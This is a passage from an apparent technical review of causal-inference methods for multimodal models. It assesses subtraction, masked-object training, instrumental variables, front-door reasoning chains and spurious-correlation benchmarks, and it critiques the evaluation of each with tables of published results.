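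Subtraction is neither backdoor nor front-door adjustment. Backdoor adjustment averages over a common cause of input and output, but the mug is part of the input. In Wu and colleagues' graph, the context is a mediator because it lies on a path from the input to the prediction. Front-door adjustment keeps the effect that passes through its mediator, whereas subtraction tries to remove it. One advantage of subtraction is that researchers can measure the model's reaction to context by editing the input, without assumptions about unrecorded causes. But the method assumes that the effects of context and meaning simply add together, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely in a large model.

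α and β are chosen to maximise F1 on validation data. This rewards accuracy without measuring independence from context, so the correction may keep a misleading cue that also works in the validation data.

On sarcasm detection, subtraction raised F1 from 85.54 to 86.21 for Qwen2-VL-7B and from 84.38 to 85.00 for InternVL2.5-4B, both after fine-tuning. Unlike most papers in this field, this one reports spreads for its main results, and those for these F1 scores are 0.3 to 0.6 points, about as large as the gains. On sentiment analysis, Qwen2-VL's accuracy rose from 69.79% to 71.46%, but its F1 averaged over the classes fell from 61.15 to 60.68. Subtraction also triples the computation needed for each prediction.

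A more elaborate version trains separate networks to correct for text and image context, with a router that selects corrections for each post. It reached an F1 of 87.20 with Qwen2-VL. The router selected no correction for 93% of posts and identified only 6.5% of the posts that needed just the image correction. With perfect routing, F1 would be 91.59, but that target is too optimistic because the labels for perfect routing depend on the correct answers.

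### Training captioners on masked pictures

Subtraction can also guide training. *See or Guess* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) covers an object in a training picture with a black box and penalises the captioner if the object's name remains likely. In one picture, a man is training a black poodle. When the poodle is covered, the captioner writes that the man is stretching in a field.

The covered picture affects the next word directly and also through the words the captioner has already written. One version of the penalty uses the total effect, which includes both routes. The other uses the natural direct effect:

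P("black poodle" | real picture, words) − P("black poodle" | covered picture, words).

Both terms use the same preceding words, from the caption of the covered picture, so only the picture differs. In practice, the loss uses log probabilities averaged over all positions in that caption. Training increases the difference while also fitting the human captions as usual.

The table gives the share of captions that mention the covered object, before and after training with the direct-effect penalty. These figures are not comparable with ordinary CHAIR scores because the pictures are edited. The CIDEr scores are for unedited MS-COCO pictures.

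| Captioner | Flickr30k (%) | MS-COCO (%) | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClipCap | 20.45 → 19.64 | 64.05 → 63.04 | 126.9 → 125.7 |
| BLIP | 12.14 → 9.53 | 33.70 → 30.43 | 153.4 → 153.7 |
| BLIP2 | 8.01 → 7.51 | 30.28 → 29.26 | 154.2 → 155.1 |

Errors fall for all three captioners, with little change in caption quality. BLIP2, the largest, improves much less than BLIP, and Cao and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to test larger models.

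As in the erased-object experiments on retrieval, the network learns from real changes to the picture. But training and test pictures both use black boxes, so a captioner may partly learn to handle the boxes. For one covered picture, the improved BLIP described "a couple of black screens", which Cao and colleagues count as a success. They also show correct captions for pictures where an image generator replaced the object, but only as selected examples.

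In another test, BLIP was trained on almost five times as many captions about men as about women, and the ratio was roughly reversed for testing. When the people in the pictures were covered, the share of captions that described women as men fell from 38.3% to 34.3%. On the unedited pictures it fell only from 13.9% to 13.3%, or 13 fewer errors among 2,034 captions, which could easily be chance.

### Instrumental variables for medical questions

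An instrumental variable makes it possible to estimate an effect when the confounder is unrecorded and no suitable mediator exists. Suppose health-conscious patients are more likely to take a drug and also more likely to recover. A clinic sends vouchers for the drug to a random half of its patients. The voucher is a valid instrument if it

1. changes how many patients take the drug,
2. is unrelated to health-consciousness and other confounders,
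3. affects recovery only through the drug.

If vouchers raise use of the drug from 20% to 60% and recovery from 50% to 58%, the estimated effect is 8 / 40 = 0.2. The drug raises recovery by 20 percentage points among patients who took it because of the voucher, provided that the voucher discouraged nobody from taking it.

*Dual Causal Inference* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines this idea with backdoor adjustment in DCI, a system that answers questions about medical images. DCI has one dictionary of 64 typical image features and another of frequent medical terms. As in most earlier systems, attention from the current input sets the weights of the dictionary entries. DCI then computes an instrument I and a confounder C from the same image and question. Its training objective makes I informative about the combined image and question features X, but uninformative about C and the answer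 A. A small network turns I into the features from which DCI predicts the answer.

It is hard to see how the vector I could be a valid instrument. The voucher works because chance decides who gets it, whereas the image and the question completely determine I. An unrecorded patient trait that influences the image can therefore also influence I. Making I independent of C does not prevent this, because C is just another vector the network computes from the same data.

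The objective also misstates the third condition. A valid instrument can be associated with the outcome, as a voucher for an effective drug is associated with recovery. In DCI, the answer has to pass through I, so if I contained no information about the answer, the system could only guess. The ordinary training loss presumably prevents this by encouraging I to retain that information.

The table shows accuracy in percent on three medical datasets.

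| Version | VQA-RAD | SLAKE | PathVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither adjustment | 78.3 | 83.0 | 59.9 |
| Dictionaries only | 80.9 | 85.8 | 63.9 |
| Instrument only | 81.4 | 85.2 | 61.1 |
| Both (DCI) | 82.5 | 88.6 | 66.4 |
| DCI with random dictionaries | 76.5 | 83.6 | 59.4 |

With random dictionaries, DCI does worse than with no adjustment on VQA-RAD and PathVQA, and worse than the instrument-only version, which has no dictionaries, on all three datasets. In CATT and DCIN, random dictionaries produced part of the gain. The dictionaries' contents therefore matter in DCI, and extra parameters alone do not explain its results. PMC-CLIP, a network trained on biomedical images and text, converts the medical terms, which are frequent concepts from the training data, into vectors. These vectors may help by providing medical knowledge rather than by representing confounders.

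SLAKE-CP is a better test of deconfounding because it redistributes SLAKE's questions so that common answers differ between training and testing. DCI scored 52.9% on it, compared with 49.2% for DeCoCT, the best earlier method, which trains on counterfactual examples. DCI also led DeCoCT by 3.7 points on ordinary SLAKE, so the shift did not increase its advantage. Its lead over M3AE, a pretrained model without a causal method, grew from 5.3 points on SLAKE to 7.5 on SLAKE-CP. Xu and colleagues do not report an ablation on SLAKE-CP, so it is unclear whether the dictionaries or the instrument contributed to this increase.

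### A written chain of reasoning as the mediator

Language models often answer better if they first write out their reasoning. Several methods, so far applied to text-only models, treat this written reasoning r as a front-door mediator between a question q and an answer a. The inner sum of the front-door formula then averages P(a | r, q′) over all possible questions q′, weighted by P(q′).

*Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has the model reason in short notes instead of full sentences. Its system, ACPS, generates nine sets of notes and sorts them into four groups by similarity. The size of each group estimates P(r | q). For each group, ACPS takes one set of notes, adds two similar worked examples to the prompt, and asks for three answers. It then chooses the final answer by a vote among the twelve answers, weighted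 by group size.

This procedure treats the question as fixed and so leaves out the average over other questions q′, which is the step that removes the confounding. Without that average, the formula becomes Σ_r P(r | q) P(a | r, q), which is the ordinary P(a | q). In the numerical front-door example from the start of the report, the same omission would give the observed 0.77 instead of the adjusted 0.67.

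For questions that come with documents e, ACPS uses a conditional version of front-door adjustment. Dropping the average over other questions q′ leaves Σ_e P(a | q, e) P(e), a backdoor adjustment for the documents that does not correct the model's unrecorded bias. ACPS selects its worked examples for their similarity to the current notes, not in proportion to P(q′), so they do not replace that average.

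*Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes CFD-Prompting, which omits the same average. The method replaces names in the documents and uses the share of answers that change as P(a | r, q, e). If nine of ten altered versions still give the original answer, that answer gets a value of 0.1. This may be a sensible way to detect answers that ignore the documents, but it does not estimate the probability of the answer.

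Both methods nevertheless beat a majority vote among reasoning chains. With GPT-3.5-turbo, ACPS gave exactly the right answer to 61.3% of questions in HotpotQA, which require facts from several documents, compared with 54.7% for the vote. CFD-Prompting averaged 48.4% over four datasets, compared with 45.3% for the vote. Replacing the similar worked examples in ACPS with random ones lowered its HotpotQA score to 59.2%, so some of the gain comes from better prompts. The other models tested had 3 to 8 billion parameters.

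The front-door conditions are also doubtful. The model can still read the question when it answers, so the question can affect the answer without going through the reasoning. The same biased model writes the reasoning, but the graphs have no arrow from the bias to the reasoning. Adding one would open backdoor paths on both sides of the mediator. Li and colleagues note that a model may write reasoning to justify an answer it was already likely to give.

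Yamaguchi, Nishida and Chijiwa (2025) provide direct evidence against the first condition for multimodal models. In *Rationale-Enhanced Decoding for Multi-modal Chain-of-Thought*, they had Gemma 3 describe a picture before answering a question about it, then replaced the description with one written for a different picture and question. The table shows accuracy on GQA in percent.

| Input besides the question | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B |
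|---|---|---|
| Picture | 40.00 | 45.34 |
| Picture and its description | 41.08 | 41.76 |
| Picture and unrelated description | 41.88 | 41.75 |
| Its description only | 40.15 | 37.87 |
| Unrelated description only | 7.40 | 16.21 |

When the model has the picture, the content of the description makes almost no difference to the answer. The results were similar when the model wrote a scene graph, a structured list of objects and their relations. Most of the picture's effect on the answer therefore bypasses the text, so a front-door estimate through the text would miss most of that effect.

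Yamaguchi and colleagues increase the influence of the text by multiplying two sets of word probabilities, one based on the picture and the other on the text. This still leaves a direct route from the picture to the answer. Removing the picture before the final answer would close that route, but the effect on the score depends on the kind of text used. Compared with using the picture alone, using only a description lowered the 12B model's score by 7.5 points. Using only a scene graph lowered it by 1.1 points and raised the 4B model's score by 3.4. Even with the picture removed, the model's biases could still affect what it writes about the picture.

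## What the reported tests can and cannot show

The systems use different scores, so they cannot be ranked by their gains. To show how much of each system's gain remains over a non-interventional control, the table gives its total gain over the base model and its gain over the closest control in the same paper. Each score is a single figure, with no measure of spread over repeated training runs.

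| System and base model | Total gain | Gain over control | Control | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VC R-CNN, Up-Down | 8.2 CIDEr | 3.0 | same task without adjustment | MS-COCO |
| VC R-CNN, AoANet | 5.6 CIDEr | 3.0 | same task without adjustment | MS-COCO |
| IOD features, Transformer | 2.4 CIDEr | 0.7 | same detector without adjustment | MS-COCO |
| IOD features, AoANet | 1.0 CIDEr | 0.2 | same detector without adjustment | MS-COCO |
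| IOD features, Up-Down | 9.4 CIDEr | 3.6 | same, but of doubtful origin | MS-COCO |
| Complete CIIC, Transformer | 4.5 CIDEr | unknown | none | MS-COCO |
| DICv1.0, Up-Down | 2.9 CIDEr | 1.7 | ConceptNet facts only | MS-COCO |
| CATT, Transformer | 3.2 CIDEr | 1.9 | random starting dictionary | MS-COCO |
| DCIN, GPO | 5.6 rSum | 4.1 | random starting dictionaries | Flickr30k |
| DCIN-ek, GPO | 8.0 rSum | 4.9 | unadjusted co-occurrence table | Flickr30k |
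| DeVLBert, ViLBERT | 4.1 recall at 1 | unknown | none | Flickr30k, zero-shot |
| Causal-LLaVA, LLaVA 7B | CHs lower by 2.1 | unknown | none | MS-COCO |

The share of the gain that remains depends heavily on the control. Wang and colleagues, for VC R-CNN, and Liu and colleagues, for the IOD, used controls that leave out only the adjustment, and 20% to 54% of the gain remains against these. The controls for DICv1.0, CATT and DCIN differ from the full systems in more than the adjustment, and 59% to 73% remains. Closer controls would probably lower the figures for these three systems.

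DCIN-ek, from *Towards Deconfounded Image-Text Matching with Causal Inference*, is an exception, because its control changes only the numbers in a table and 61% of the gain remains. However, about half of that remainder reflects harm from the unadjusted table.

### Why a standard test set rewards P(Y | X)

Even a perfect control would show only that the adjusted layer raises the score. Whether a higher score means less confounding depends on the test data.

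Captioners usually train with log loss, which is −log q when the model gave probability q to the word that actually came next. If word y follows input x with probability P(y | x), a model that predicts q(y | x) has an average loss of

−Σ_y P(y | x) log q(y | x).

This is smallest when q(y | x) equals P(y | x). Any other prediction does worse on test data that follow the training distribution, including P(y | do(x)) wherever it differs from P(y | x).

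In the fork example, the observed probability was 0.76 and the adjusted probability was 0.55. The table gives the average loss for each probability on ordinary test pictures and on pictures in which someone has paired forks equally often with cake and soup.

| Predicted probability of "fork" | Loss on ordinary pictures | Loss on rearranged pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 (observed) | 0.55 | 0.79 |
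| 0.55 (adjusted) | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The adjusted prediction is better only on the rearranged pictures. The test pictures in a standard MS-COCO split are ordinary ones, because they come from the same collection as the training pictures. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) describe the same situation in VQA v2 in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*. Examples in VQA v2 are assigned at random, so questions, pictures and answers are related in about the same way in training and testing.

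The same argument applies to CIDEr, recall and accuracy as to log loss, because they are also averages over test examples and the best choice for any of them depends on P(Y | X). A higher score on a standard split therefore cannot by itself show that a model learned P(Y | do(X)). With unlimited data, a higher score would even be evidence against that, since a model that had replaced 0.76 with 0.55 should score lower.

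### Small samples and direct counts of errors

Real training sets are finite, though, and a restriction that would increase error with unlimited data can reduce it when examples are few. Suppose a network has only 10 training examples of this cutlery and estimates the rate of "fork" from them. Pulling the estimate halfway towards the adjusted value of 0.55 reduces its typical (root mean square) error from 0.135 to 0.125, because the estimate then varies less from sample to sample. With 1,000 examples, the same pull raises the error from 0.014 to 0.105.

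An adjusted model could therefore do better on a standard split, especially with rare objects. But pulling the estimate halfway towards 0.97, which is as far above 0.76 as 0.55 is below it, would help by the same amount. The benefit comes from regularization, which means restricting a model so that it doesn't fit its training examples too closely. It isn't evidence that 0.55 is the right value. If this is how the adjustment helps, the gain should shrink as the training set grows, and an ordinary regularizer should produce some of it.

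A fall in CHAIR is harder to dismiss, because CHAIR counts a concrete error and fewer errors are welcome whatever the reason. But on standard test pictures, good guesses from context also lower CHAIR. Suppose the half-hidden cutlery is a fork in 76% of these pictures and a spoon in the rest, and the captioner always writes the word it considers more likely. It writes "fork" with either the unadjusted probability of 0.76 or the adjusted 0.55, so the adjustment doesn't change the caption. If cake made up only a tenth of all pictures, the adjusted probability of "fork" would be 0.27, and the captioner would write "spoon", naming an absent object in 76% of these pictures instead of 24%.

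A lower CHs on a standard split can come from better recognition or better guessing. CHAIR is more informative on object pairs that never occur together in training, where Rohrbach and colleagues found more errors.

### Two warnings from visual question answering

Researchers in visual question answering had a similar problem in 2020. They used VQA-CP ("changing priors"), a version of the VQA data in which the common answers to each type of question differ between training and testing. Two methods, HINT and SCR, had raised an Up-Down model's accuracy on it by 8 to 10 percentage points. Both used hints from people, such as maps of where someone looked, to make the model rely on the relevant part of the picture.

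In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the training with hints that pointed to irrelevant or random regions. The table shows percent accuracy on VQA-CP v2, averaged over five runs.

| Hints | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (Up-Down alone) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Relevant regions | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0 | 49.2 |
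| Random regions, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random regions, changed at every pass | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The differences in results between the kinds of hint were not statistically significant. With every kind, accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to between 70% and 76%. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the methods worked by weakening what the model had learned about which answers were common. They then removed the hints and added a penalty that pushed the score of every answer, right or wrong, towards zero. Applying this penalty to 1% of the training data gave an accuracy of 48.9%.

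For backdoor and front-door layers, the closest equivalent test uses random dictionaries. These kept less than half of the gain at best, so the dictionary's content does matter, and the result for HINT and SCR does not carry over directly. The HINT and SCR result does show that a method can pass a test designed to detect bias without working the way its inventors describe.

A program can also score well on some questions in the shifted test, VQA-CP, without using the picture. VQA-CP sorts questions into 65 types by their first words, groups them by type and answer, and assigns each group to training or testing. Teney and colleagues pointed out that this makes the answer frequencies in the two sets roughly the inverse of each other. They wrote a program that ignored the picture and guessed at random, favouring answers that were rare in training for that type of question. It got 83.3% of yes-or-no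 questions and 49.3% of number questions right, more than any published method they compared. An ordinary Up-Down model got 43.0% and 12.2%.

Many published methods also exploited this inversion, sometimes unintentionally. VQA-CP had no official validation set, so most researchers chose their settings on the test set. To check performance on ordinary questions, they retrained the model on VQA v2, whose answers are more balanced. This hid the accuracy that the model trained on VQA-CP had lost on those questions.

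Teney and colleagues demonstrated the problem using a simple regularizer that pairs questions with random pictures and penalises the model if it still favours the right answer.

| Test | Up-Down (%) | With the regularizer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP test set | 38.8 | 55.4 |
| Held-out questions from the VQA-CP training set | 64.7 | 54.2 |
| VQA v2, after retraining | 59.9 | 57.2 |

The regularizer beat the best published result in their comparison (52.0%) but lowered accuracy by more than 10 points on questions like those in training. When the model is retrained on VQA v2, the drop appears to be less than 3 points. They recommended testing one trained model on both kinds of data and averaging small gains over several runs. The same precautions apply to SLAKE-CP, the shifted medical test on which DCI did well.

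These results concern models from 2020, and later work has qualified them. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that the image features often lacked the information the hints referred to. Hint-based methods did much better once the researchers corrected for this, so the features may partly explain the earlier failure. Researchers have also studied shortcuts other than common answers. *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024) cites a 2022 benchmark by Si, Meng and colleagues titled *Language prior is not the only shortcut*.

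### Benchmarks for spurious correlations in multimodal models

Large multimodal models learn from so much data that nobody can list all the associations in it, let alone reverse them. Recent benchmarks therefore use pictures in which a familiar association leads to the wrong answer.

*MM-SpuBench* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) started from pictures that CLIP misclassified. GPT-4V identified the misleading features and wrote 2,400 multiple-choice questions about nine kinds of bias, including backgrounds, co-occurring objects and unusual sizes. In one picture, someone holds a boot over a bathroom sink, and a model called the boot a container for liquids. GPT-4V scored 80.9% on average and a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 scored 33.7%. Guessing would give 25%.

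The questions have no matching versions without the misleading feature, so a wrong answer may just mean the picture is difficult. GPT-4V may also have had an advantage on questions it wrote.

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison that MM-SpuBench lacks. For each object, GPT-4 proposes cues that often accompany it, such as a road for a fire hydrant. A detector then ranks pictures by how clearly they show the cue. *SpurLens* takes the 100 MS-COCO pictures that show the cue most clearly and the 100 that show it least clearly, and asks a model whether the object is present in each. It does this separately for pictures with and without the object. The table shows the percentage of "yes" answers from each model.

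| Model | Object and cue | Object, no cue | Cue, no object | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 95.3 | 80.1 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 96.9 | 86.4 | 6.8 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 95.0 | 80.0 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 95.6 | 79.6 | 21.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0 | 67.6 | 11.2 | 1.4 |

All five models miss more objects when the cue is absent and report more objects that aren't there when it is present. Qwen3.5, a small model from 2026, still shows the bias, although its gaps are the smallest of the five on these MS-COCO pictures. The figures are for the cue with the largest gap for each object, so a typical cue would have less effect. The pictures with and without the cue may also differ in other ways. For example, hydrants away from roads may tend to be smaller or partly hidden.

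A further experiment by Hosseini and colleagues comes closer to an intervention. They deleted the parts of each picture that showed the object, so the model never processed them. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 35.3% of MS-COCO pictures with a strong cue and in 15.1% of pictures without one. On another dataset, they also found a gap of about 6 points in simple classifiers that used only a vision encoder's features. This is a problem for *Causal-LLaVA*, which leaves its vision encoder unadjusted.

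Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected 124 misleading patterns from questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. For each pattern they generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without. They kept only patterns for which the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 points in one of three models, which partly explains the low scores. On the original photographs, the best of 15 models scored 37.9%, below the 40.7% expected from guessing.

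Fine-tuning on the generated pictures with the cue raised Llama 3.2 11B's accuracy on unseen patterns from 41.6% to 80.0%. The SpuriVerse team suggests that models can learn to avoid shortcuts in general. But accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73.4% to 56.8%. The model may have partly learned to avoid the obvious answer, much like the program that guessed rare answers on VQA-CP. Adding ordinary questions to the training data gave a better balance, with 71.2% on unseen patterns and 64.7% on ordinary questions.

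Several 2026 benchmarks use pictures generated or edited to break familiar associations. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) pairs original pictures with counterfactual versions and asks yes-or-no, multiple-choice, and open-ended questions about them. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) introduces ContraSense, a set of generated pictures that contradict common sense. Such tests can show that a model relies on context, but they do not provide a correct value of P(Y | do(X)) to compare its predictions against.

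### A test with a known confounder

A program that generates simple scenes could supply that value, because its author would set every probability. Shrestha and colleagues also recommended synthetic data, because researchers then know which parts of each picture matter.

For each scene, the program would choose cake or soup with equal probability, then choose one of two cutlery handles. Handle A would appear in 80% of cake scenes and 20% of soup scenes, and handle B in the rest. It would then write "fork" or "spoon" in the caption, with probabilities that depend on both the food and the handle.

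| Handle | "Fork" with cake | "Fork" with soup | Observed probability | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

Food is a confounder here because it influences both the handle and the word. The captioner would receive only a crop of the handle, while the adjustment layer could use the recorded foods to build its dictionary. The observed difference between the handles is 54 percentage points, but the causal effect is 15 points.

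After training, researchers would show the model handle A and record its probability for "fork". A value near 0.76 would mean it had learned P(Y | X), and a value near 0.55 would mean it had learned P(Y | do(X)). A layer that applied the formula exactly, apart from the NWGM approximation, should give 0.60.

A single measurement of this kind would not be enough, because a regularizer that pulls every prediction towards 0.5 would also lower the prediction for A and raise the one for B. The researchers should therefore retrain the model with different strengths of confounding. As the share of handle A's scenes that contain cake rises from 50% to 95%, with both foods still equally common overall, P(Y | X) rises from 0.55 to about 0.87, while the adjusted value stays at 0.55. A regularized model's prediction would still rise, but more slowly.

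The experiment would need four models, each trained with several random seeds:

- an ordinary captioner
- the same captioner with the adjustment layer
- the same captioner and layer with a random dictionary
- a reference model that estimates the word probabilities separately for each food and then averages them with equal weights.

The reference model should give about 0.55 at every strength of confounding. If it does not, the experiment itself is faulty. Researchers should choose all settings using scenes and strengths of confounding that the final test does not use. If the earlier argument about training and input-dependent weights is right, the adjustment layer will follow P(Y | X).

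A front-door version would hide the food labels and add a mediator, such as a napkin whose colour depends only on the handle. The word in the caption would depend on the napkin and the food, so the handle would affect the word only through the napkin. Researchers could then add a direct effect of the handle on the word and measure how far the estimate moves from the true value, to see how much the direct connections in DICv1.0 and CATT matter.

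A method that passed would still have to work on photographs. Researchers could take pictures that show cake and clearly visible cutlery, and use an image editor to replace the cake with soup. The correct word would not change, so the model's probability for "fork" should not change much either. They could also replace the cake with a different cake to measure how much the editing itself affects this probability. To find other pairs to test, they could use *SPELUNKA* (2026), which searches for unexpected associations by extracting objects and settings from automatic captions.
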